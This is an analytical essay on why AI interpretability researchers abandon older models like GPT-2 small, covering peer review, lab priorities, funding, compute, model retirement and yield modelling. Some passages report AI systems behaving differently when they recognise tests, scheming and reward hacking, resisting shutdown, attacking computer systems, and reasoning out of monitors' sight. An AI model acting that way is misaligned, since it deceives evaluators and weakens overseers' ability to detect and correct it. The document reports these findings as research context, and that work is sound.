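Repeating an analysis on each new model is also risky. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* action against people who submit large numbers of papers with small variations on the same theme. A group that wrote one paper for every new release could face such action, and so could a group that wrote many small papers about GPT-2 small.

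### Larger models and higher-impact journals

Scientific papers that use larger models also tend to be more successful. Trišović and colleagues found that, among papers published since 2020, using a model with ten times as many parameters was associated with a journal impact factor 0.9 points higher and 1.2 times as many citations, after accounting for field and year of publication. (A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year.)

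For example, a model with 70 billion parameters is about 565 times as large as GPT-2 small. If the pattern held over that whole range, using the larger model would go with an impact factor higher by

0.9 × log₁₀(565) ≈ 2.5 points

and about 1.65 times as many citations.

The analysis doesn't show that reviewers reward size, because it didn't include their decisions. We can't tell from it whether journals turned down similar papers that used smaller models. Well-funded groups can afford larger models, and they may publish in better journals because of their reputation or the quality of their other work. Researchers may also save their most expensive experiments for their best ideas. Or larger models may produce better results, in which case reviewers would be rewarding the results. Citations are even weaker evidence about reviewers, since they come from readers after publication.

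Trišović and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Their calculations accounted for only about 9% of the variation in impact factor and 14% of the variation in citations. The calculations also covered all of science, where most people use models as tools, and measured model size instead of age, even though a small model can be brand new. A better test would be to send reviewers copies of the same paper that differed only in the model and compare the scores.

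### Venues that don't require novelty

Researchers who want to study an old model can submit their work to venues that put less weight on novelty. At TMLR, reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Reviewers who are unsure about readers' interest should generally assume it exists. They can't reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough or doesn't set a new benchmark record. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, even a modest contribution is enough.

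TMLR also publishes replications, but they have to do more than repeat the original experiments. A student project that only reruns a published study could be rejected for lack of interest, but TMLR might accept a systematic test of whether a method works under other conditions. The best replications can earn TMLR's Reproducibility Certification if they add substantial analysis. A team that checked an old GPT-2 circuit with better tools would have a good chance of meeting these standards. TMLR also selects some papers that may be presented at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, which gives them some of the visibility of a conference paper.

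Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki asked reviewers for ACL 2023, an NLP conference, to score a paper's soundness separately from how exciting they found it (*ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*). ACL Rolling Review still does this, and it accepts reproductions as contributions. A reviewer who finds GPT-2 small boring can therefore say so without calling the research unsound. But the overall recommendation takes both scores into account, so a careful but dull paper remains at a disadvantage.

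The Alignment Journal announced its editors and scope in 2026. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model disappeared. They welcome refutations and other negative results, and they don't require strict novelty. These policies remove much of the advantage of studying a new model, although the editors particularly welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier models.

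But the journal is a poor fit for much of the work researchers could do on old models. Its editors reject interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A researcher who mapped another circuit in GPT-2 small would have to add such a claim or publish elsewhere.

Publishing in a less selective venue may also do less for a researcher's career. Rogers and Augenstein observed that almost every hiring and grant committee treats a low acceptance rate as a sign of quality. Their article appeared in *Findings*, a series that one NLP conference created in 2020 for solid papers, including those on unfashionable topics. They expected the series to remain a second-tier outlet and to affect the careers and grants of the people who published there.

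## How AI laboratories, funders and model access steer the choice

Researchers choose a model long before reviewers see their paper. Employers, mentors and funders can influence that choice, and so can the cost of running each model. Much of the pressure from people comes from the relevance incentive, which favours models in current use.

Preferring models that people use is different from preferring new ones, though the two are easy to confuse because the models in use are mostly recent. If a university group released a small experimental model that nobody went on to use, a paper about it would be novel but have little bearing on safety. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and still sold access to it in mid-2026, so a study of how it treats distressed users would have mattered long after the model stopped being new.

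Many safety researchers worry most about systems that don't exist yet, so they study the existing models they expect to resemble those systems, usually the most capable ones. This case for using newer models depends on the expected resemblance, and it is weaker for studying any mechanism that old and new models share.

### Two laboratory teams change course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, sets out this reasoning in detail. The team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced in it that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. They now start from a problem that people need to solve before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual work. They then look for a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress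 on that problem, and try the simplest methods first.

Part of the explanation is that recent models, unlike earlier ones, show hints of scheming, exploit flaws in how training rewards them, and recognise when they are being tested. But the team was also disappointed with interpretability. Its members had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt they had learned little in the first six months, because they were improving reconstruction accuracy without knowing what that improvement was useful for. When they finally tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, the tools were good at finding unexpected things inside a model, but worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

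The team's main example is work that Anthropic did on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The basic calculation is

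v = a(test) − a(real), h′ = h − αv

Here a(test) is the model's internal activity on a prompt stating that it is being tested, and a(real) is its activity on a prompt stating that it is talking to a real user. The difference, v, should mostly represent the idea of being tested. During an alignment test, researchers multiply v by a chosen strength α and subtract the result from the model's activity h. With αv subtracted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

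The 8% is not a good estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The true rate could be higher, because the correction only partly removed the awareness. It could also be lower. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour measured. The team doubts this happened, but it also considers the tests contrived. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* says more cautiously that misaligned behaviour increased "in some cases".

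Even so, the example is good evidence of the relevance incentive. Anthropic was about to release the model, and its own tests no longer measured what the company needed to know. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, that researchers couldn't have studied this kind of behaviour a year earlier.

It is a weaker argument for giving up old models altogether, because the technique was simple and researchers can learn it on an old model. Nanda's exercises for beginners include making a steering vector for GPT-2 small from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. A researcher could invent and debug a method like this on a laptop, then apply it to the model where the problem occurs.

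The DeepMind team doesn't recommend starting exploratory work with GPT-2 small. It thinks researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise, because the model is so far from the frontier. The team accepts that great projects on GPT-2 small are possible, but wants a more convincing justification for them.

The team also argues that less explored settings offer more easy discoveries, and that being the first to examine a new behaviour is a big advantage. If this is right, a model yields fewer new discoveries as people explore it, which is what exhaustion would look like. But the team offers this as a judgement from experience, without figures. Its example compares sparse autoencoders with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Since sparse autoencoders are a method, the comparison provides little evidence on whether researchers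 had exhausted any particular model.

The team's disappointment with reverse engineering suggests a limit in the method. The team lists obstacles on which there had been little progress, such as the errors that sparse autoencoders leave in their reconstructions, but it doesn't rule out overcoming them with more time and investment. Nanda also believes that most of what remains unexplained in a model matters little for safety. If he is wrong, the team left much unexplained that was worth knowing.

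The Google DeepMind team also addresses the suspicion that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. It says the company gives it a lot of autonomy, and that people outside the companies had argued for a similar approach. Neither point rules out a subtler influence from access to models. Laboratory staff can look inside unreleased models and read transcripts from their training, so they can make easy discoveries that outsiders can't compete for. The team attributes part of the success of Anthropic's team to this access. It believes its own approach also suits outsiders, but they can't be the first to look inside a closed model.

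One commenter objected to the announcement on the grounds that researchers can rarely predict what a major discovery will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that they expected to work within ten years. The DeepMind team partly agrees and wants some curiosity-driven research to continue, though its members disagree about how much the field needs. They think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

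A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have misbehaved in the real world, for example by attacking other people's computer systems, and researchers need to find out why. Another is that people who monitor newer models by reading their written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

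Researchers investigating an incident have to study the model that caused it. But Anthropic also had to compare Claude Mythos 5.2 with its predecessors to discover that it had changed. The incentive to do relevant research can therefore keep an older model in use as a baseline, although probably only for a generation or two.

### Mentors, funding and jobs

Laboratory researchers also influence what newcomers study. MATS, a training programme in AI safety, pairs them with experienced mentors, including Neel Nanda, who has supervised about 60 participants. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* describes his 2025 selection process, in which applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task, about 32 joined a paid five-week online programme, and the best 8 or so continued in Berkeley for 12 weeks. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a first phase of the same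 size for the next round. Because the programme also pays participants, a mentor's interests have some of the same effect as a funder's.

Nanda's interests favour recent models. According to *Neel Nanda*, his MATS page for prospective applicants, he works backwards from what people will need by the time AGI arrives to identify problems they can study on "today's models".

His advice to newcomers, as of September 2025, was more mixed. He told them to practise the core techniques on GPT-2 small, and recommended Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a good default for experiments. He recommended Qwen3 because it comes in many sizes, each model can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and most of the models use all their weights for every word. Models that use only a fraction at a time tend to be larger, so they need more expensive hardware.

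Nanda also warned newcomers about fads. He said a line of research becomes popular for a year or so, makes some progress and runs into limits, and then the field moves on. People who catch up by reading old papers may join just as everyone else is leaving. His main recent example was a run of papers with small refinements to sparse autoencoders, so he was warning about methods, not models. But when a method goes out of fashion, researchers can also lose their reason to use an old model if they chose it mainly because tools for that method already existed.

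By contrast, he considered reasoning models neglected. Most interpretability techniques explain how a model produces a single word. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and each word is partly random and influences those that follow, so researchers may need different techniques. This is a scientific reason to choose a newer kind of model, whether or not anyone deploys it.

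The choice of project can also affect a newcomer's chances of getting a job. Nanda told newcomers that published research is their best credential, because employers want evidence of skill that is hard to fake. He added that a recommendation helps more if the employer knows and trusts the mentor. Someone who wants to work at a laboratory therefore has good reason to pick a project that its staff will find interesting. It is unknown how often this incentive decides which model people study.

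Other mentors use different criteria. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* lists reasoning models among his interests, along with strange behaviour in models "in the wild". These interests are far from the Mary-and-John circuit that Conmy, now at Anthropic, worked on earlier. In MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, the main requirement is that projects draw on parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts. Sharkey kept this requirement for a later MATS cohort, and he considered the method ready to move from toy networks to real language models. A small, well-studied model like GPT-2 small would be a reasonable next step, since researchers could compare the parts they found with published circuits.

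Grants can encourage researchers to use either newer or older models. If a funder asks how a project will reduce the danger from future systems, applicants have a reason to choose a recent model. But if the grant lasts only six months, they also have a reason to choose a model with ready-made tools, because building new ones could take most of that time. A funder that mainly wants a better method, or a check on an earlier result, may not mind which model applicants use.

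Research supported by a laboratory doesn't always study that laboratory's newest model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, worked on open-weight models as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Among other things, they tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This matters to any company that relies on such methods, whichever model the researchers used.

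Commercial interest can also reach people who have worked on very old models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, but also studied neurons in much larger and newer models. Altman may have been interested mostly in the work on newer models.

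### What keeps researchers with an old model

Whatever employers and funders prefer, a researcher has to be able to run the model. If each weight takes up two bytes, which is a common format, the memory needed just to load a model is

- GPT-2 small: 124 million × 2 bytes ≈ 0.25 gigabytes
- Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open-weight model: 27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 gigabytes
- the largest Llama 3.1 model, from Meta: 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

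The first fits on any laptop, the second is too big for most individual graphics cards, and the third needs many specialised cards working together. Experiments need even more memory because researchers also record the model's internal activity. Nanda once advised MATS applicants not to run the 405-billion-parameter model themselves unless they had experience, even though he thought the most interesting behaviour tended to occur in the largest models. Hardware costs therefore counteract the incentive to study more relevant models, especially for researchers without access to a laboratory's computers.

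Ready-made tools also affect which model researchers choose. The *Model Selection Guide*, part of an online textbook on interpretability, recommends GPT-2 small for beginners because it is fast, well studied and covered by many tutorials. It also recommends GPT-2 small for research on sparse autoencoders, because others have already trained and published autoencoders for it. For serious research, though, it suggests Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also published versions saved during training. It recommends larger models for research on how models recall facts, since small ones have learned too few.

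A researcher who changes models usually has to replace tools like these, and some newer tools are much more expensive to build. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Both networks start as copies of the model being explained, so a team studying a model with 27 billion parameters would have to train two more networks of that size.

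GPT-2 can be the obvious choice for a person working alone. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post from November, describes replacing the components in every layer of GPT-2 with more readable substitutes to trace how the model produces a particular behaviour. This took three types of auxiliary network, one of them from an earlier project on the same model. The same method on a much larger model would need more of these networks, and each would take longer to train.

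Laboratory staff may also stay with older models because they already have tools for studying them. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers when a user announces a harmful purpose. On 129 multiple-choice questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly, its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when they added a harmful purpose to each question. Suppressing a single internal feature connected with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. Anthropic had released newer and more capable models by then, but the researchers could use features that colleagues had already extracted. That would be a sensible reason to choose the older model, though they don't give it as theirs.

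Laboratories can also make newer models easier to study by publishing tools for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their tool for several popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. They published the code and a public online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Releases like these weaken one of GPT-2 small's main advantages. People also build tools for models that are already popular, and those tools can then attract more researchers to the same models.

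### When a company withdraws a model

Low costs and good tools give researchers a reason to stay with an old model, but only while they can still use it. When the owner of a closed model withdraws it, researchers have to switch to another model, even in the middle of a project.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often model retirement affects medical research. They used GPT-4o to search 61,077 abstracts for papers that had applied a specific language model to a biomedical task. Limiting the results to the 50 most common models left 5,242 papers with 8,931 model mentions. Commercial models with a traceable version accounted for 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%.

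In 42% of all mentions, the company had withdrawn the model before publication or was due to withdraw it within two years afterward. These cases can only involve commercial models with a traceable version, and they make up about 54% of the mentions of such models (3,715 of 6,936). Both percentages could rise, because Wolfrath and colleagues counted models without an announced retirement date, such as GPT-4o, as remaining available. They could also fall if companies postpone retirements.

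Only 2.9% of the mentions were of a model that had already been retired when the paper appeared, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it on 28 October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that date. A team that had tested the model's behaviour and submitted a paper to ICLR that September would have received its reviews on 11 November, two weeks after the model was retired, and couldn't have run any further experiments on it that reviewers requested.

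Model lifespans vary widely. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 for retirement in October 2026, more than three and a half years after its release, but gave GPT-5 only about 16 months, until 11 December 2026. A researcher who starts a two-year project on a closed model can't safely assume it will still be available at the end. The newest model on sale will often have the most time left, so the risk of retirement gives researchers a reason to choose new models even if they don't care about novelty or relevance.

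The study covers people who use models as tools. In safety research, the retirement of models mainly affects outsiders who test how closed models behave. Outsiders, including staff at rival laboratories, usually can't examine a closed model's internals even while it is available. When another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted being shut down, Google DeepMind could only speculate about the cause because the models were closed.

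A company that retires a model can keep the weights, so its own staff can go on studying the model and the company could let outsiders back in later. Outside researchers would need a promise of access as well as a promise to preserve the weights. Without access, they can't check old findings about the model or find out whether there was more to learn from it.

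## Telling exhausted knowledge from abandoned attention

Reviewers, employers, funders or a model's retirement date can lead researchers to leave the model while there is still a lot to learn from it. Telling whether that has happened requires knowing how much work researchers were putting in and how much they had left to find.

### Four reasons for a decline

Suppose researchers make findings about a language model at this rate:

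findings per year = q × E × R

E is the number of researcher-years that researchers spend on the model that year. R is the number of findings that present methods can still reach. The ease of discovery, q, is the share of R that one researcher-year turns up, so the yield, or findings per researcher-year, is q × R. If 100 findings remain and q is 0.01, each researcher-year produces one finding, and 20 researcher-years produce 20. Each finding lowers R by one, so if q stays the same, the yield drops as the work goes on.

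Two other quantities matter. U is the number of all the discoverable facts about the model that nobody knows yet, including those that will take methods nobody has invented. V is the average value of the remaining findings for the question that researchers want to answer, such as how to make models safe. Output can then decline in four ways:

- **Exhaustion:** the yield falls because R is running out, and U is small too, so better methods wouldn't help much.
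- **Method limit:** the yield falls because R is running out, but U is still large. A better method could bring more of it within reach.
- **Abandonment:** E falls, while the yield and V both stay high.
- **Low value:** E falls and the yield stays high, but V is low. Plenty of findings remain and few are worth the effort.

When researchers leave a model because the remaining findings have little value, this can easily look like abandonment, since findings are still easy to make in both cases. GPT-2 small, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments. A researcher could spend decades documenting how the model handles each one. The rate of new findings would hardly drop, but few people would learn anything they could use.

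When Neel Nanda says that most of what remains unexplained in a model matters little for safety, he is describing low value. He could be right even if a linguist would find the same material fascinating, because V depends on the question. V can also change, as when someone discovers that a minor fact about an old model holds in the models people use now, which makes that fact more valuable.

Several of these things can happen to one model at once. Half the researchers might leave for a newer model while those who stay find the work getting harder.

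### Two models with the same record

Model A and Model B are imaginary. With present methods, researchers can make 100 findings about Model A and 1,000 about Model B. Each finding about Model B is harder to make, so q is 0.001 for Model B and 0.01 for Model A. Both models start with 20 researcher-years of work a year. All of Model A's researchers stay, while some of Model B's leave every year.

| Year | Findings (A and B) | A: researcher-years | A: yield | A: findings left | B: researcher-years | B: yield | B: findings left |
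| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 980 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 64 | 16.3 | 0.98 | 964 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 20 | 0.64 | 51 | 13.3 | 0.96 | 951 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 20 | 0.51 | 41 | 10.8 | 0.95 | 941 |

The number of findings declines in the same way on Model A and Model B, even though researchers have made 59% of the findings within reach on Model A and only 6% on Model B. A year's work on Model A now produces half as many findings as it did at the start, while a year's work on Model B still produces nearly as many.

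A record of researcher-years would separate the two. It would also allow a rough estimate of R, because each finding lowers the yield by q. On Model A, 20 findings lower the yield from 1.00 to 0.80, so q is 0.20/20 = 0.01 and R at the start was 1.00/0.01 = 100. On Model B, 20 findings lower the yield only from 1.00 to 0.98, so q is 0.02/20 = 0.001 and R at the start was 1.00/0.001 = 1,000. Fisheries scientists use this calculation to estimate how many fish a closed population held before fishing began.

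The estimate is very sensitive to error when many findings remain. A researcher who measured Model B's second-year yield 5% too low, at 0.93, would conclude that R had been about 290. If they measured it 5% too high, the yield would appear to have risen and they would get no estimate. So a good record of yield could show that plenty of findings remained on Model B without showing how many.

Even with a perfect record, we couldn't tell whether researchers had learned everything there is to know about Model A or had only reached the limit of their methods. If there were another 900 facts about Model A that no present method could discover, every number in the table would be the same.

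The equation also assumes that findings are separate and equal in size. Real findings overlap, and some turn out to be wrong, which reopens the question. Findings can also make later work easier, as the Mary-and-John circuit did by giving researchers a procedure and a standard of comparison. So q can rise as R falls, and a steady yield doesn't prove that there is a lot left to find.

### Why researchers leave before the findings run out

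Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, proposed in 1976, explains why an animal might leave a patch of food before it runs out. The longer a bird feeds at one berry bush, the more slowly it finds berries, but flying to another bush takes time. Charnov's rule, as restated in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1988), is that the animal should leave when its intake drops to the "average capture rate for the habitat".

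Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, give the rule for a habitat in which all patches are alike:

F′(t\*) = F(t\*) / (T + t\*)

F(t) is the food an animal has gained after time t in a patch, T is the travel time between patches, and t\* is the best time to leave. The left side is the rate at which the animal is still gaining food at t\*, and the right side is its average rate over a full cycle of travelling and feeding. If it stayed longer, it would feed at a below-average rate and lower its average.

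Where patches differ, the animal should leave each one when its rate there falls to the average for the whole habitat. Let g be the average yield that researchers could get by moving among all the available models, after allowing for the time it takes to switch. They should then leave a model when q × R falls to g. At that point R equals g/q, so

share of findings left behind = g / (q × R at the start) = g / starting yield

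Models A and B both have a starting yield of 1.0. If g is 0.5, researchers leave either model when half of its findings remain to be made. If a run of promising new models raises g to 0.9, they leave when 90% remain, although neither model has changed. If g is above 1.0, they never start on either model.

Calcagno and colleagues proved the general result behind this example. When one type of patch improves, the best length of stay becomes shorter in every other type worth using. Some patches are so poor compared with the rest that a forager should leave as soon as it arrives.

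Travel time has the opposite effect, because if only the journey gets longer, it is best to stay longer too. For researchers, much of the journey is replacing their tools. When a laboratory publishes tools for a new model, it shortens the journey and gives researchers a reason to leave their current model sooner, with more left to find in it.

The theorem describes what a forager should do to gain the most food per hour, but researchers may behave differently. They don't know a new model's yield until they have worked on it, and many of them work on the same model at once. They want papers, jobs and grants as well as findings. Suppose a finding about an old model brings half as much credit as one about a new model. A researcher could then earn more credit by moving from an old model with a yield of 1.0 to a new one with a yield of 0.6, even though they would make fewer discoveries.

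A researcher's departure from a model is therefore weak evidence about how much remains to be learned from it. It suggests that the researcher expected to do better elsewhere, which could be true whether the model was nearly exhausted or barely understood.

### What happens when hackers search for bugs

Nobody has measured this for interpretability research, but economists and computer scientists have studied something similar in software security. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside hackers for each valid security flaw they report in its software. Hackers choose which programmes to work on, and new programmes keep appearing.

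Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform, up to February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of launch, and then the number declined roughly in proportion to

t^(−0.4)

where t is the time since launch. By this formula, a programme receives about 40% as many reports at ten weeks as at one week, and about 16% as many at a hundred weeks. Some programmes departed from the pattern. Reports to Twitter stayed almost constant, and those to the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after its launch.

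Maillart and colleagues then looked at individual hackers. They multiplied the total reward a hacker had earned by their k-th bug by how often hackers got that far. Within a single programme, the reward grew as k^1.40 but the frequency fell as k^(−1.85), so the expected payoff changed as

k^1.40 × k^(−1.85) = k^(−0.45)

Within a single programme, the payoff at the tenth bug was about 35% of the payoff at the first. Across all programmes together, the payoff at the kth bug rose slowly, as k^0.19, and was about 1.5 times as high at the tenth bug as at the first. Hackers therefore had good reason to spread their work over many programmes.

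These figures don't show that the bugs were running out. One hacker might stop after three bugs because the fourth is too hard to find, while another stops because a better programme has just opened. Both would look the same in the data, and the calculation treats any decision to stop as if the chance of finding another bug had dropped to zero. Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how much time hackers spent. They could measure output, which corresponds to q × E × R, but not yield.

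Programmes as a whole found more bugs than you would expect from the figures for individual hackers. The number of bugs found rose with the number of hackers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hackers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences in skill and outlook. Each hacker soon finds the bugs that suit their approach, but a newcomer can find others.

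If this is right, one person can reach a method limit long before everybody else does. Newcomers to an old language model might then make progress where researchers experienced with it are stuck. But the comparison is between programmes, and hackers may have gathered where there were more bugs, so it doesn't show that adding people to a given programme would have produced the extra discoveries.

#### Whether new programmes draw hackers away

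Maillart and colleagues also estimated how many reports existing programmes received in months when others launched. In the simplest version of the estimate, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. The estimate used 1,212 monthly observations, more than 35 programmes could have supplied in the little over two years since the platform opened, so the data must have covered more programmes or a longer period.

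They expected new programmes to do the most harm to the oldest ones, but found the reverse. In the version that best allowed for lasting differences between programmes, the estimated loss was

1.24 − 0.076 × (age of the existing programme in months)

which comes to about 1.2 reports for a programme that had just started, 0.3 after a year and none after about 16 months. One likely reason is that old programmes receive few reports anyway, so they have few to lose. Something similar may happen with language models. A new release probably draws most of its researchers from models of the past year or two, because the people who were likely to leave GPT-2 small for something newer have already gone.

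A later study with much more data casts doubt on the idea that new programmes draw researchers away from older ones. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 monthly observations and over 50,000 valid reports. Their main estimates were 0.07 to 0.15 fewer reports for each new programme on the platform, with margins of error that included zero.

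Sridhar and Ng's result doesn't rule out that new programmes draw a meaningful number of reports away from existing ones. The typical programme received only four valid reports a month. If ten new programmes launched in the same month, a loss of 0.07 to 0.15 reports for each would total 0.7 to 1.5. The programmes they studied had also all started by invitation only, and hackers in such programmes may be more loyal.

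Sridhar and Ng object that Maillart and colleagues may have confused cause and effect, because companies could have joined the platform after seeing that existing programmes were receiving many reports. But launches would then coincide with busy months, which would tend to hide a loss of hackers to new programmes, so this can't explain why Maillart and colleagues found one.

In both studies, programmes received fewer reports as they aged. Sridhar and Ng estimated that a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th. They attribute this to bugs becoming harder to find. Ng worked at HackerOne, which would not have wanted this result because its business depends on persuading customers that old programmes remain worthwhile. But Sridhar and Ng also had no record of hackers' hours, so some of the decline could be due to hackers leaving.

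#### Where the comparison with language models fails

The most important difference is that software changes. Companies update their code, which creates new bugs, and they sometimes open more of it to hackers. Sridhar and Ng couldn't measure either effect and think both may have hidden part of the decline. A model with fixed weights gives researchers nothing new to study, so this difference alone should make its yield fall faster.

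Other differences suggest that returns may diminish more slowly in language model research than in bug hunting. Fixing a bug leaves one fewer to find, but explaining one mechanism in a model can help researchers explain others. Only the first hacker to report a bug is rewarded, so finding it again is wasted work, whereas a second research team that independently reaches the same result provides useful confirmation.

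Bugs are also much easier to count than findings about circuits. A company can check whether a reported flaw lets an intruder in, and pays only if it does. An explanation of a circuit may be mostly right but leave out several components and need revision two years later, so it's unclear how many findings it should count as.

Bug bounty hackers and interpretability researchers may have similar motives. Sridhar and Ng estimated that a programme that raised its bounties by 10% would receive only 1% to 2% more valid reports, and they conclude that many hackers care more about experience and reputation than about money. The true response to pay is probably somewhat larger, because they couldn't account for how serious each bug was. If interpretability researchers have the same priorities, a modest grant for studying old models might attract few of them unless the work also helped their careers.

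### Measuring yield

The most direct way to tell Model A from Model B is to measure findings per researcher-year. Nobody has done this, even for GPT-2 small. The number of authors is a poor substitute for researcher-years, since one author may have worked on a paper full-time for a year and another may have only commented on a draft.

Published papers also leave out most failures. Suppose ten people spend a year on a model and each makes one finding. Some years later, ten people try again, but only five make a finding each, and the other five publish nothing. Anyone relying on the papers would count five findings from five researchers and conclude that the yield was still 1.0 findings per researcher, when it had fallen to 0.5.

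Fisheries scientists have long had a similar problem. They can seldom count the fish in the sea, so they rely on the catch per unit of effort, such as the number of fish caught per hour. Maunder, Harley and Hinton, in *Are the apparent rapid declines in top pelagic predators real?*, give the basic assumption as

C = q × E × A

where C is the catch, E the fishing effort and A the abundance of fish. The catch per unit of effort, C/E, is then q × A. This is the equation for findings with fish in place of facts, and it works as a guide to abundance only if q stays the same.

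Often it doesn't. In *Experimental demonstration of catch hyperstability from habitat aggregation, not effort sorting*, Dassow, Ross and colleagues tested this in a Wisconsin lake in 2018. Over 12 weeks they moved largemouth bass out of one basin until the population had fallen from about 350 to 25. Each week three anglers, picked at random from a fixed group of seven, fished there for the same number of hours. The catch rate followed

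catch per hour = q × N^0.47

where N is the number of fish. If the catch rate were proportional to the number of fish, the exponent would be 1. At 0.47, removing 90% of the fish lowers the catch rate by only about 66%. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. The bass preferred the shallow water near the shore, and the anglers knew to fish there, so they went on catching fish at a good rate as the population shrank.

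Researchers also look where they expect to find something. Much of the work on GPT-2 small has focused on attention heads, which are easier to interpret than the feed-forward layers. If researchers keep moving to whichever part of a model is most productive, they can keep the yield high until the productive parts run out. For example, if R falls from 1,000 to 500 while better targeting doubles q from 0.001 to 0.002, the yield stays at 1.0.

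The yield can also stay high because the less successful people leave first. Dassow and colleagues ruled this out by using a fixed group of anglers, but they describe earlier research on trout in British Columbia that found it. Catch rates there stayed high across lakes open to the public, where the more skilled anglers fished the lakes with fewer trout, but not in experimental lakes where a single angler did all the fishing.

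The same thing could happen in a research field. Suppose five specialists each make 1.5 findings a year about an old model and five occasional contributors each make 0.5, for an average of 1.0. As findings become scarcer, everyone's rate drops by a third, and the occasional contributors give up. The specialists now make 1.0 finding a year each, so the average is still 1.0.

Yield can also mislead in the other direction. Dassow and colleagues note that catch rates sometimes collapse because the fish have become harder to catch, even though most of them are still there. Maunder and colleagues suspected something similar when the records of Japanese fishing boats showed steep falls in catch rates of large ocean fish. One explanation they considered was the "stupid fish hypothesis", that the most easily caught fish are caught first. A method limit is similar in that researchers quickly make the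 findings that suit their tools, and then the yield collapses while most of the model is still unexplained.

### Three other tests

Researchers can detect a method limit by trying a new method on an old model. Suppose that after four years, existing methods can reach 41 of Model A's remaining findings but not the other 900. If a new method brings 200 of those 900 within reach and q stays at 0.01, the yield rises from 0.41 to 2.41. No method could raise the yield this way if the model were exhausted.

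When a new method yields nothing useful on an old model, the result is harder to interpret, because the method may be bad. Success can also mislead. People who develop a method often try it on GPT-2 small because they know what it should find, and rediscovering a known circuit doesn't add to knowledge of the model. Those who get nothing useful from an old model may not publish, just as with older methods. A new method also usually brings new people, whose fresh outlook could account for some of the findings. Separating the effect of the method from that of the outlook would require giving one group the new method and a similar group the old one, with equal time on the same model.

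Researchers can also try to measure directly how much of a model they can't yet explain, for example by using the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder. If a demanding measure showed that almost nothing remained unexplained, that would be strong evidence that there was little left to learn from the model.

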